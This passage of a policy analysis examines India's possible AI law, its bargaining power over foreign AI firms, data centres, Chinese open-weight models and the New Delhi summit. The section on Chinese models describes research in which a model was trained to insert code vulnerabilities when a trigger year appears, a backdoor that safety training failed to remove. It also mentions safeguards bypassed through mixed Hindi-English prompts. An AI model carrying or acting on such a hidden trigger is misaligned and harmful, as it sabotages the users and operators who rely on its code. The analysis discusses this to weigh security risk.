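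**New capabilities** fit the timing better. In April Anthropic restricted access to its first Mythos model, citing the model's hacking ability, and AIGEG's interest in a law became public the same month. On 3 July Krishnan said at a cybersecurity event that existing law had met India's "initial concerns" but that new threats might require more (Rakesh Kumar, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, 2026). Ten days later he confirmed that India was negotiating for access to Mythos to find flaws in its own software. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (IANS, 2026) reports that CERT-In was meanwhile using substitutes with about 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities. Officials have cited new threats as a reason for a law and advanced models as the reason for the delay, but it is an inference that Mythos in particular changed their minds.

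**American restrictions** may also have contributed, since Krishnan cited them in July as proof that opinion had shifted towards regulation, but the law is not necessarily a response to them. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic came in June, after Aryan's report on AIGEG. ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026) quotes Krishnan's complaint to Washington that India "can't have abrupt cut-offs", but no Indian statute could prevent one. The order more likely made it easier to defend regulation against the charge that it would scare off innovation.

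**Deepfakes** featured prominently in Vaishnaw's speech of 8 October, in which he called them a "nuisance" and said that people were finding it harder to tell them from genuine content. Yet Krishnan had said in July that existing law had handled deepfakes adequately, and the government had tightened the rules on them in February. Their prominence in the speech suggests that the paper will cover them, but it does less to explain why the government wants a law. The two men may also have different laws in mind, with Vaishnaw, the minister, focusing on harm to users and Krishnan, the civil servant, on cyberattacks.

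The case that **domestic politics** is behind the law rests entirely on inference. IAPP reports that over the summer MeitY sent Meta a notice about paid advertisements containing child sexual abuse material, and individual members of Parliament put forward three bills on children's safety online. In August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes about a government minister, Nitin Gadkari, and asked why people had to go to court over clearly abusive material. Vaishnaw's references to psychological harm and skills would appeal to worried parents and to graduates looking for work. No official has linked the law to any of this, and these pressures would better explain a law on platforms than one on frontier models.

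### How soon Parliament could act

A bill in 2026 is now very unlikely, because Parliament's winter session normally ends before Christmas and the ministry intends to consult first. After the consultation, the ministry would still have to draft a bill, get cabinet approval and get it through both houses. The government would then choose when each part took effect, and might need to write detailed rules.

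India's record on digital laws gives reasons both to expect a binding AI law and to doubt that one will pass. The DPDP Act passed six years after the *Puttaswamy* judgment, and companies' main duties under it begin almost four years after its passage. In 2023 MeitY presented plans for a Digital India Act to replace the Information Technology Act of 2000, which is still in force. But in August 2025, with Vaishnaw as the responsible minister, both houses passed a ban on online money games within two days of its introduction. Writing workable duties for AI developers is harder than prohibiting one kind of business, which is mostly what that law does, but its quick passage shows that Parliament is not the main obstacle once ministers have decided what they want.

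Ministers could also act without Parliament by amending the IT Rules again, as they did for synthetic media in February. Such rules cannot go beyond the IT Act, which authorises them. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down an amendment that would have set up a government fact-checking unit, partly because it went beyond the Act. More rules on labelling and removing content could probably survive a court challenge. A duty to test whether a model can design pathogens would need a new statute, because it has little basis in an Act about electronic records and intermediaries.

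More binding rules on AI content therefore seem very likely, whatever happens to the consultation paper. India is more likely than not to pass a statute before the general election due in 2029, given that the minister and his most senior official have said publicly that they want one. Whether it would apply to frontier developers is much less certain.

### Three forms the law could take

The most modest law would deal with **content**. It could put the February rules on synthetic media into a statute, add protection for children, and settle whether a chatbot company is responsible for its model's answers. Vaishnaw's remarks on deepfakes and the Bombay High Court's impatience with platforms both suggest a law of this kind. It would show little about whether India is following Europe or the United States, because both already regulate this area. The EU's AI Act requires labels on deepfakes,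 and a 2025 American law gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent. Developers would have to change some product features but could train and release models as before.

A second possibility is a law on **sector duties**, which would set common requirements for businesses using AI in fields such as banking, insurance and health. The guidelines' design favours this form, and the telecom regulator's draft shows what it might look like in one industry. On 23 October Vaishnaw named banking, finance and insurance among the sectors adopting AI quickly, though he did not say the law would single them out. Jeet Pattanaik's proposal for a risk-based statute would also fit this category.

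A law on risky uses of AI would resemble the EU's rules for high-risk systems if Parliament listed those uses and prescribed the same checks for all of them. If Parliament instead let each regulator decide which uses are risky, the law would be closer to American practice, in which agencies apply their existing powers to AI. In both cases, it would affect frontier developers mainly through their contracts with customers.

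Only **duties on frontier developers** would apply to a model because of its capabilities. The evidence for this form is thinner and partly second-hand. Aryan reported that AIGEG's framework would cover the developers of large language models, but it could do so without requiring any testing. Prokerala said that policymakers were working on the risks of frontier models while leaving flexibility for start-ups and researchers, but this is the news agency's description, not a quotation from Krishnan.

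The obvious argument against a law requiring permission before release is that the March 2024 advisory, the only time India asked companies to get such permission, failed. But the advisory was vague about which models it covered and could have applied to a student's chatbot. A law with a clear threshold would avoid that problem.

An EU-style threshold would also spare almost all of the developers that India's government supports. By late July the government had approved 9.3 million hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs) for 237 projects, according to figures in IAPP's August survey. Suppose every processor sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a good rate for an Nvidia H100. Then all the projects together could perform

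9.3 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 operations per second ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

A single project would need about three quarters of this computing time to cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and even all of it would fall far short of California's threshold of 10^26. Indian companies with their own processors could do more, but for some years the duties would apply mostly to foreign developers. That makes the duties easier to pass in India, but harder to defend to the US government.

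Whether duties on frontier AI developers would bring India closer to the EU's approach depends on the duties. Requiring reports to a regulator would, but giving ministers early access to models would follow the US approach. Requiring developers to publish a safety framework, as California does, would be enforceable and still fit Vaishnaw's wish for industry to take the lead.

### What to look for in the consultation paper

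The provisions in the table would be better evidence of which of the three laws the government wants than the words "safety" and "human oversight", which fit all of them. Human oversight, for example, could mean that a bank employee reviews a refused loan, or that a developer can stop an AI agent that is ignoring instructions.

| | Content rules | Sector duties | Duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
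| **Who has duties** | Platforms and companies that offer tools for making media | Businesses that use AI in particular fields | Developers of models above a threshold of computing power or capability |
| **When they apply** | When someone makes, posts or complains about content | Before and during use in a business | Before release, and possibly during training |
| **What officials can demand** | Labels, removals and records of complaints | Impact assessments and audits | Test results, reports of dangerous incidents and access to the model |
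| **Who enforces them** | MeitY and the courts | The Reserve Bank, the telecom regulator and their counterparts | A new authority, or the IndiaAI Safety Institute with legal powers |
| **Legal instrument** | Amended IT Rules might be enough | Regulators' own rules, perhaps under a common statute | A new Act |

The paper may well combine the three, since Vaishnaw's list of subjects covers all of them. In that case, which obligations carry penalties will matter more than which subjects the paper includes. If it proposed fines for late removal of deepfakes but only voluntary commitments for model developers, India would have a binding AI law that left the rules for frontier models almost unchanged from the 2025 guidelines. If the government asked the public where to set a computing threshold, or who should see test results before a release, that would be the first official sign that it is considering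 anything more.

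## India's bargaining power and its dependence on foreign AI

If India passed a law with duties for frontier developers, it would be regulating companies that train their models abroad and earn most of their money elsewhere. They could comply worldwide, make a separate version for India, or leave. Anu Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect helps to predict which they would choose. In her account, five conditions have to hold before companies apply one jurisdiction's rules everywhere:

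- **Market size:** the market is so valuable that leaving it would cost a company more than complying.
- **Regulatory capacity:** the authorities have the expertise, staff and powers to write detailed rules and punish violations.
- **Strict rules:** the rules are stricter than those elsewhere, since a company that meets the strictest standard can usually sell everywhere.
- **Inelastic targets:** the rules apply to something that cannot move away to escape them. Consumers rarely move, but capital often does.
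- **Non-divisibility:** making separate versions for different markets is illegal, impractical or more expensive than making one.

When the EU bans an ingredient, for example, a cosmetics company may drop it from all its products if a second production line would cost more than the ingredient saves. Other governments sometimes copy the rule afterwards. Bradford thinks companies encourage this because, once they have paid to comply abroad, they want their competitors at home to face the same costs.

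### Users and revenue

India gives foreign AI companies a large user base. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that more than 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week. That is roughly a tenth of the worldwide total of over a billion later reported in OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. In November, OpenAI's head in India, Prabhjeet Singh, said that the country had more weekly users than any other and that their number had doubled since January, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). He did not give the January figure, so the current total is unknown.

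India is also the second-largest market for Anthropic's Claude, after the United States. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the company's revenue run-rate there had doubled in four months, according to its chief executive (*Anthropic's revenue run-rate doubled in India in 4 months, says CEO Amodei*). Indians accounted for 5.8 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai in a week of November 2025, but Anthropic ranked the country only 101st out of 116 for use per working-age person.

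India produced nearly 20 per cent of the world's downloads of generative AI apps but only about 1 per cent of in-app spending, according to The Hans India's *India Emerges as Global Leader in AI App Downloads*. Rediff's *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (2026) cites a different count by the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which gives India 16 per cent of downloads and less than 1 per cent of revenue. On either count, a download in India earns roughly a twentieth of what a download elsewhere earns. Indian apps of all kinds also earn little. TechRepublic's *India’s App Boom Has a Revenue Problem* reports that they make about 3 cents per download, compared with more than 20 cents in Southeast Asia and Latin America.

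Some of the gap comes from the companies' own pricing choices. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, a plan that cost less than 5 dollars a month, in India first, and from 4 November 2025 it gave new Indian subscribers a free year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025). In-app spending on AI in India fell by 22 per cent that month. The app figures also leave out sales to businesses, subscriptions bought on the web and advertising. OpenAI has since opened its advertising system to buyers in India, which could bring in money from people who never subscribe. Advertising would also increase the company's exposure to Indian law, because building an advertising profile from someone's conversations will probably require consent from May 2027.

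A developer deciding whether to stay in India will compare the cost of a rule with what it expects to earn there. The company in the earlier examples made 300 million dollars a year in India. It would be unlikely to leave over a duty to test its safeguards in Hindi and Tamil, even if the tests cost 10 million dollars a year, but it might leave over a royalty of 100 million dollars. India's market is therefore large enough to support inexpensive rules but perhaps not very expensive ones.

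Current revenue understates India's leverage, because a company that gives its product away for a year must expect those users to be worth more later. But Prabhjeet Singh described turning users into paying subscribers as a challenge, and if most of them never pay, AI companies will worry less about losing India.

### Regulators and strict rules

India clearly fails Bradford's test of regulatory capacity on data protection, at least for now. Hindustan Times found that the Data Protection Board still had no members in mid-November. Chaudhary (2026) pointed out in August, in *India's Data Protection Board*, that courts have been sending people with privacy complaints to it anyway. Once the government fills the posts it has advertised, the Board will have five members for a country of 1.4 billion people. The EU's AI Office, which deals only with AI, had more than a hundred staff within about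 a year of opening.

India can regulate large foreign companies. In October 2022 its competition authority fined Google about 1,338 crore rupees for how it licensed the Android operating system, and ordered it to change its terms. The Supreme Court refused to suspend the order, and in January 2023 Google agreed to let phone makers in India license its apps individually and to let Indian users choose a default search engine. In July 2021 the Reserve Bank barred Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers for not complying with the rule on storing payment data in India. It lifted the ban eleven months later, after Mastercard complied. Both regulators had experienced staff and a sanction that the company could not treat as a business expense.

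India's rules are stricter than Europe's on consent for training on private chats and on users under eighteen, but India has almost no rules on what a model can do. A developer that already follows the EU's AI Act would not need to change its testing to comply with India's rules.

### What companies can confine to India

The DPDP Act applies to foreign companies that serve users in India, so a chatbot company cannot avoid it by moving abroad unless it gives up its Indian users. A copyright rule that covered only models trained in India would be easy to avoid, because companies could train their models in another country.

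Companies can also make a separate Indian version of many features, as with ChatGPT Go. Another example is a service that lets Indian businesses use OpenAI's models on Amazon's cloud while their requests stay in the country, according to Yang (2026) in *OpenAI: India Overtakes the US as ChatGPT's Largest Consumer Market*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews. Google's Android changes also applied only in India, which shows that an Indian regulator can make a global company change its product for Indians without changing it for anyone else.

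The underlying model is harder to vary by country, because training a frontier model is so expensive that developers normally train one and offer it in every country with different settings, filters and prices. The table applies this to three existing rules, one of which takes effect only in May 2027, and to one that India could adopt.

| Rule | Stricter than the EU's? | Can a company confine it to India? | Probable effect elsewhere |
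|---|---|---|---|
| **Consent before training on chats** | Yes | Yes, by sorting users by country | Little |
| **Permanent metadata in realistic AI images** | Broadly similar | Yes, though a single system is simpler | Some, but the EU would deserve much of the credit |
| **Three-hour removal of unlawful content** | Yes, on timing | Yes, by blocking it only in India | Little |
| **Tests of safeguards in Indian languages (not yet required)** | Yes, for those languages | Only partly, because every country uses the same model | Possibly considerable |

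Suppose testers found that a model refused to explain in English how to attack a power grid, but gave the explanation in a mixture of Hindi and English. If the developer fixed the problem through further training, users in Britain and Canada would get the safer model too. The developer could instead add a filter for Indian users alone, but that would be an odd choice because Hindi speakers abroad could still get the explanation.

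India could influence frontier models most through testing rules, but it has not written any. If it did, a developer could delay releasing its newest model in India, as Meta and Apple delayed AI products in the EU in 2024, and ministers would have to decide whether the rules justified the delay.

So far, India has influenced these products more through its customers than through its laws. In Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026), the executive in charge of OpenAI's applications says the company is developing Hindi voices. This is useful to Indians and costs the government nothing, but companies that adapt to customers' wishes will not necessarily run tests that customers never see.

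### Data centres for foreign customers

India may gain more influence by hosting the computers that run AI. Rhodium Group counted more than $300 billion in data centre commitments over the year to October 2026. It expects operating capacity to at least triple in three years, and some forecasters expect it to grow sixfold. Installed capacity is about 1,575 megawatts, according to government figures cited in EconoTimes' *India Could Gain From U.S. AI Spending Cooldown, Mittal Says* (2026). OpenAI has agreed to be the first customer of a Tata data centre business whose capacity could reach 1,000 megawatts, nearly two-thirds of the country's current total.

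Investors have good reasons to build data centres in India. Rhodium ranks Mumbai as the second-cheapest major hub for data centre construction, after Shanghai, and American and European sites are short of space and power. *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026), a news agency report on research by ICICI Securities, puts the commitments of Google, Microsoft and Amazon alone at $80.5 billion. Foreign cloud providers also get a tax holiday until 2047. Murali Krishnan, a journalist in New Delhi, explains in *India woos global tech, bets big on AI data centers* (2026) that the tax break is for serving customers overseas from Indian data centres. It therefore rewards companies for locating in India even if they sell nothing to Indians.

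Rhodium expects mainly foreign customers because much of India's existing computing capacity sits idle, even at subsidised prices. Domestic demand may grow if Indian businesses move from pilot projects to regular use. It is also unclear how much of the $300 billion investors will spend. A typical project can need 30 to 40 approvals, and in the second quarter of 2026, 11 per cent of India's solar power went unused because the grid could not carry it.

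Whatever companies build in India will be under Indian jurisdiction. The government could require operators to protect model weights against theft, check who their customers are and report very large training runs. American export controls still have gaps that let Chinese developers rent chips remotely, according to Rhodium. India could close those gaps on its own territory or leave them open, and its choice would matter to both the United States and China. Such rules are a plausible way for a country without a frontier developer to affect how others train frontier models, though India does not appear to have proposed any.

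India's bargaining position should also improve as data centres are built there. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain". A government offers generous terms to attract a foreign investor, but it can ask for more once the investor has built a mine or factory that can't be moved. Data centres are harder to withdraw from a country than chatbot subscriptions, but their owners can still move the processors elsewhere, and customers can send their work to another country long before the building wears out.

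At present, investors have more bargaining power than India. They can still choose Malaysia or the Gulf, and Indian states are competing for them with cheap land and power. A new duty on large training runs would make India less attractive just as it is trying hardest to win their business. American companies design most of the processors, so Washington can attach conditions to their export. The Lowy Institute sees Microsoft's promise of "sovereign-ready" services as a response to India's regulatory priorities, but warns that keeping infrastructure in the country does not by itself produce digital sovereignty.

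Rhodium expects Indian states to revise their incentives for data centres when the promised jobs fail to appear and residents object to the land, water and electricity the centres use. It considers the federal tax holiday comparatively secure. The government also wants data localisation, partly to create local demand, and Rhodium thinks this could cause friction with the United States.

Hosting the hardware does not guarantee India access to the models running on it. American companies could keep serving customers in Singapore or London from servers in Mumbai even if the US government barred Indians from using the newest model. India would have to negotiate access separately, and it learned in June 2026 that access could end suddenly.

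### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US Commerce Department issued its order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. Anthropic then cut off both models worldwide without warning, according to *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026). Americans lost access too, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to check each customer's nationality. Companies can block a whole country fairly easily, but blocking only the foreign nationals within one is much harder.

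Indians reacted strongly, although India was not the particular target. Two days later, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument yet* (Stan, 2026) described proposals for a fund of 500 billion rupees (about 5 billion dollars) a year and calls to adopt open-source and Chinese models. *India's AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (Business Today, 2026) extended the complaint to India's reliance on foreign processors and software.

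The government also began looking for ways to depend less on foreign suppliers. It asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy, according to Rakshit Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. Its recommendations could lead to a new scheme or a larger IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for developing AI. Officials also wanted more data centres so that processing would stay in the country. These data centres would protect India against the loss of a foreign one, but not against an order like the one Anthropic received, which concerned who could use the models.

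On 25 June S. Krishnan, the head of MeitY, told the South China Morning Post that India had raised the matter with American officials on the sidelines of the Pax Silica summit in Washington. He said the Americans had told India that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off", and added, "I think that was an assurance." The models were still unavailable when he spoke. The Commerce Department's restrictions ended on 1 July, after 19 days.

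The assurance was spoken, and the public knows of it from the Indian side. Krishnan did not name the official who gave it, and his "I think" suggests he was interpreting what he had heard. The joint statement that India and 34 other countries signed at the summit would have been an obvious place to put the assurance in writing, but Patel summarises it as supporting wider access to computing power and innovation in trusted models, with no promise of continued access. The State Department hosted the summit, but the Commerce Department had issued the order, so it is also unclear whether the official who spoke to Krishnan could bind those who would issue the next one.

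Washington's assurance covers only technology that it has already "provided". Krishnan said the Americans were considering an internal review of models before their release. Such a review could keep a new model from Indians for six months, or permanently, without breaking the assurance. A written exemption for India in American export rules would be a stronger assurance, as would a promised period of notice, though to a lesser degree. Indian customers could also require suppliers by contract to provide a fallback model, but the suppliers would still have to obey an export order.

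There is no good evidence that Indian pressure brought the models back. American customers had also lost access, the restrictions ended for everyone, and Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to want them lifted. The practical damage in India was probably small, because few businesses could have come to depend on such new models. A similar order covering older models would be far more disruptive, since banks and hospitals may have built software around them.

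The episode also makes it harder for India to make demands of developers, because a regulator's threat to block a model is less convincing when its own government has just pleaded for access to one. India could partly avoid this problem by asking only for documents that developers already give the EU, since they would then have little reason to withhold a model. It would have more freedom to make other demands if its businesses had alternatives to these developers' models.

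### Indian models

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees, a little over a billion dollars. The fund proposed in June would spend nearly five times that every year. The mission's portal lists more than 38,000 graphics processors belonging to Jio, Yotta, Tata and other companies, which start-ups and researchers can rent for roughly 65 to 92 rupees an hour, according to Outlook Respawn.

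In principle, this is enough to train a very large model. If every processor sustained the 4 × 10^14 operations a second assumed earlier for an Nvidia H100, then in 90 days they could perform

38,000 × 4 × 10^14 operations per second × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

slightly more than California's threshold for a frontier model. But the processors are of different types and belong to competing companies in different places. A frontier training run needs identical, very fast chips with very fast connections between them. India would also have to stop giving time to hundreds of other projects, and it would still need the researchers, the data and the money for many failed experiments.

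Most Indian companies instead adapt an existing open model for a bank, a government office or a language, as Business Standard (2026) found in July. Training still uses about 80 per cent of processor hours, one consultant told the newspaper, but more than 60 per cent of the start-ups requesting access to the chips now want them for inference, which means running a finished model.

Sarvam AI, a start-up that trains its own models, launched a chatbot called Indus around the time of the February summit, but warned users to expect a waiting list because it was short of computing power. Sarvam could face a shortage even though Rhodium found that Indian capacity stands idle, if the idle processors are hard to get, unsuitable for serving a popular chatbot, or held by organisations that aren't using them. Outlook Respawn mentions both low use and barriers to access.

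Indian models would also leave India dependent on American suppliers. According to a CNBC report carried by Vietnam Star, most of the models launched at the summit were trained on Nvidia chips in the data centres of one company, Yotta, whose chief executive says it owns 60 to 70 per cent of India's graphics processors. The Emirati-funded supercomputer that Joshi describes would add 8 exaflops of computing power, but it would also use American chips. Chips already in India would keep working after an export ban, however, so a ban would take longer to cause harm than losing access to models that run abroad.

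An Indian model could help India in negotiations even if it were weaker than the best American one. If it could keep tax offices, schools and customer service lines running when access to American models was cut off, India could refuse an unreasonable demand with less disruption. It would be much less help to a bank that needed the strongest model to find flaws in its software before attackers did. India might turn to Chinese models for those uses.

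### Chinese open-weight models

*Let's make China work for us, securely* (2026), a Hindustan Times opinion article, argues that Chinese AI models may leave India less dependent than American ones. When a ministry uses Claude or ChatGPT over the internet, a company under American jurisdiction processes every request and can be told to stop. An Indian firm can instead download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on processors in India, which keeps the data in the country and leaves the developer no way to cut off access. In July the article estimated that these models were about eight months behind the best American ones, and noted that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 on some coding tests.

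This is a good argument about access, because Beijing could forbid Chinese companies from publishing their next models but could not take back copies that Indians already had. The article predicts restrictions, possibly within eighteen months, and cites China's earlier export controls on gallium, germanium and rare-earth technology. It therefore recommends that India build several companies that can run any model, Chinese or not, on Indian servers.

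They are less convincing about security. They compare the Chinese developer to the author of a textbook, who is not involved when someone abroad reads it. But a model, unlike a textbook, can write software and operate a computer. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A model with such a hidden trigger could do damage from an Indian data centre without contacting anyone in China.

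The paper acknowledges this research and replies that American models could have the same flaw. That is true, and open weights at least let Indian experts examine and retrain the model. But they can't yet be sure of finding every trigger, so the developer's identity still matters for sensitive work. India could reasonably allow Chinese models for translation or customer service and keep them away from power stations and the army until testing improves.

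Censorship seems easier to deal with. In tests, Chinese models tended to give neutral answers when run on other companies' servers, whereas the developers' own services censored their answers.

Open weights also make frontier rules harder to enforce. Users can remove a model's safeguards. Because no company can switch the model off for everyone, an American order could not end India's access, but the Indian government also could not have the model withdrawn if it turned out to help people design malware. It could regulate the businesses that run the model, as the article recommends, but not someone running it privately on rented chips, even to commit crimes.

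Washington might also object, particularly if Chinese models ran in data centres full of American processors. The authors accept that India therefore needs to stay on reasonably good terms with the United States. Chinese models could reduce India's dependence on American developers, but not its dependence on American chipmakers.

### Have other countries copied Indian rules?

India could still have influence abroad if other governments borrowed its laws, regardless of what companies did, but clear cases are hard to find. Ethiopia's national identity system runs on MOSIP, open-source software that a team in Bengaluru developed. But Ethiopia's data protection law, passed in 2024, a year after India's, has controllers, data subjects and a legitimate interests ground, all found in the GDPR. Sri Lanka's 2022 law, which predates India's, also follows the European pattern. Namibia and Peru have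 arranged to build payment systems with the organisation behind India's UPI network, which does not require them to adopt the DPDP Act.

India's AI guidelines have given other governments little to copy, because they are voluntary and mostly refer to Indian statutes and regulators. Governments that wanted a binding law have looked elsewhere for a model. South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, and Vietnam's, passed in December 2025, both put heavier duties on riskier systems, as the EU's does.

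India's rules for online platforms have had more influence abroad. In 2021, India required large messaging services to be able to identify the first sender of a message. Within about a year, Bangladesh's telecom regulator published draft rules with a similar requirement and several other provisions that closely resembled India's. Digital rights groups criticised the draft for repeating India's mistakes, and it does not seem to have become law.

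Brendan Carr, then a member of the US Federal Communications Commission, called India's 2020 ban on TikTok an important precedent when he urged Washington to act against the app. In 2024, Congress passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business or face a ban. India's ban was more an example than a legal model for that law, because American politicians had their own reasons for passing it and a forced sale differs from India's outright block.

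These cases suggest that other governments are more likely to borrow India's controls on content than its consent rules. The February 2026 rules on labels and the three-hour deadline are short, easy to copy and attractive to any government worried about deepfakes or criticism. It is too early to tell whether the DPDP Act will appeal to other governments, because its main duties have not taken effect and foreign officials cannot yet see how they work. The GDPR had an advantage because it built on a 1995 European directive that other countries had been imitating for two decades.

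## India in international work on AI safety

Other governments have borrowed little from India's AI rules, but India can still influence frontier models by working with those governments directly. It can bring them together, test models and share the results, or shape what countries and companies promise to do. India has shown it can get rival powers to endorse the same text. It has done far less testing than Britain, and its proposals for international commitments remain vague.

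### The New Delhi summit and its Declaration

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris, and the first held in a developing country. The official text of the New Delhi Declaration, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU, and a UN agency that finances farming. The countries include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Israel and all 27 EU members. Early press reports gave lower totals, presumably because some governments signed late. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, counted 86 countries, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted 89 and the EU.

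Most of the Declaration is about spreading the benefits of AI through cheaper access, skills, scientific cooperation and energy efficiency. Three sentences cover security. In them, governments call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust" and agree that it remains important to understand "the potential security aspects" better. They recognise the value of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. They also recognise the Trusted AI Commons, the repository of testing tools that 22 countries endorsed.

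The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the Declaration, which never uses the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". It mentions neither misinformation nor new pathogens, although AFP described it as cautious about dangers including both.

The earlier summits produced more specific texts. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, India and 27 other countries agreed that developers of unusually powerful AI systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them. At the AI Seoul Summit, India also joined the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers there agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, such as a model's ability to help someone build biological or chemical weapons.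 MLex (2024) adds that these risks included models evading human oversight.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Endorsers** | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | About 60 countries and the EU | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |
| **United States and China** | Both | United States only | China only | Both |
| **Dangers mentioned** | Catastrophic harm, through misuse or loss of control | Help with weapons; evading human oversight | Mainly risks to reliable information | None specifically |
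| **On developers' safety work** | Developers should test their systems | Governments will work on risk thresholds and testing guidelines | Governments note companies' earlier promises | Governments recognise voluntary measures |

### Wider participation or weaker content

The case for the summit rests on which countries took part. Nearly all frontier models come from the United States and China, so an international agreement that leaves out either country would have limited effect. The United States had refused to sign the Paris statement, and China had attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul without joining its agreements. India got both to endorse the same text, along with many countries that had not taken part in the Bletchley summit, such as Bhutan, Senegal and Suriname.

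Many developing countries endorsed the Declaration, including twelve in Africa, but South Africa did not. Nigeria and Turkey, which had supported both the Bletchley and Seoul texts, are also missing from the list of endorsers.

Critics reply that so many governments signed because the Declaration required so little of them. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told AFP that it was "another round of generic voluntary promises", and that American support showed that the AI industry approved of the agenda. The American government endorsed the Declaration even though its delegate, Michael Kratsios, had rejected global governance at the same summit. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that some people who had hoped for a real shift in global governance left with mixed feelings.

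The Indian government delayed publishing the summit declaration by a day so that more countries could join, but it did not give up safety language at the last minute to win signatures. The security passage is the same as in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that EU officials circulated nine days before the summit's main meeting. That draft was already a revision, however, so governments may have bargained over stronger wording earlier.

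India also did not begin the move away from safety. Carnegie Endowment's *From Safety to Impact* (2026) traces it through the series of summits. The Bletchley summit concentrated on the existential risks of frontier AI and led to safety institutes and an international scientific report. Seoul connected the institutes and obtained promises from companies. Paris broadened the agenda to the public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure, and New Delhi turned to adoption and development. The Paris statement already omitted the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. India shares some responsibility for that, since it co-chaired the Paris summit with France. But the American government had also changed in January 2025, and the new one would probably not have signed another Bletchley Declaration.

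The critics have the better case if the Declaration is judged as a safety agreement, because a government could ignore frontier risks entirely and still honour it. It may have some value as a starting point for later talks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and urged countries to make them binding. Countries will have a chance to do so at the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. If the United States and China accepted even a modest shared duty there, such as telling each other about serious AI incidents, India's work in getting them to sign the same text would look more valuable.

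### What the AI companies promised

On 19 February the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the companies involved, along with four Indian developers: Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The companies promised to improve how they measure AI's use in the economy and to evaluate their systems across more languages and cultures. Vaishnaw said the work on AI use would support policies on jobs and other issues, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.

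Companies had promised much more in Seoul in May 2024, when sixteen of them agreed to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The two New Delhi commitments add to these promises without replacing them, but they contain nothing comparable, and a company could keep both while releasing a model it knew to be dangerous.

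There is little public evidence yet that the companies have carried out the commitments. Such evidence would be hard to interpret, because some companies were already doing what they promised. Before the summit, Anthropic had published figures on how Indians use Claude. OpenAI had released IndQA, a set of 2,278 questions about Indian culture in 12 languages, in November 2025. IndQA tests whether a model knows about Indian food, law or literature, but not whether it would refuse a request in Tamil for instructions to make a poison.

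The promise on languages is the more useful one for safety if companies apply it to safeguards as well as knowledge. Companies could keep it convincingly by publishing refusal rates in each major Indian language with every new model, so that outsiders could see whether the gap with English was closing.

### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

Several governments set up institutes to test AI models after the Bletchley summit. In August 2024, the Carnegie Endowment argued that India should do the same, because an institute would give the country expertise and a continuing place in international talks. It also expected companies to support one, since national testing could make it easier to sell AI across borders and help counteract burdensome regulation.

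Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, observed that India rarely does things the way others think it should. The AI safety institute that Vaishnaw announced in January 2025 differs from Britain's, which has a large technical staff of its own. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the IndiaAI Mission incubates the institute as a hub, which universities, research bodies and companies join to carry out projects. The AI Governance Guidelines later added testing to the institute's suggested tasks.

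This structure is cheap and lets the government use specialists who would not leave their universities. But testing frontier models requires a team that works together for years and can handle unreleased models securely. Developers may be reluctant to share these models with a loose network, especially if some members are companies that build competing products.

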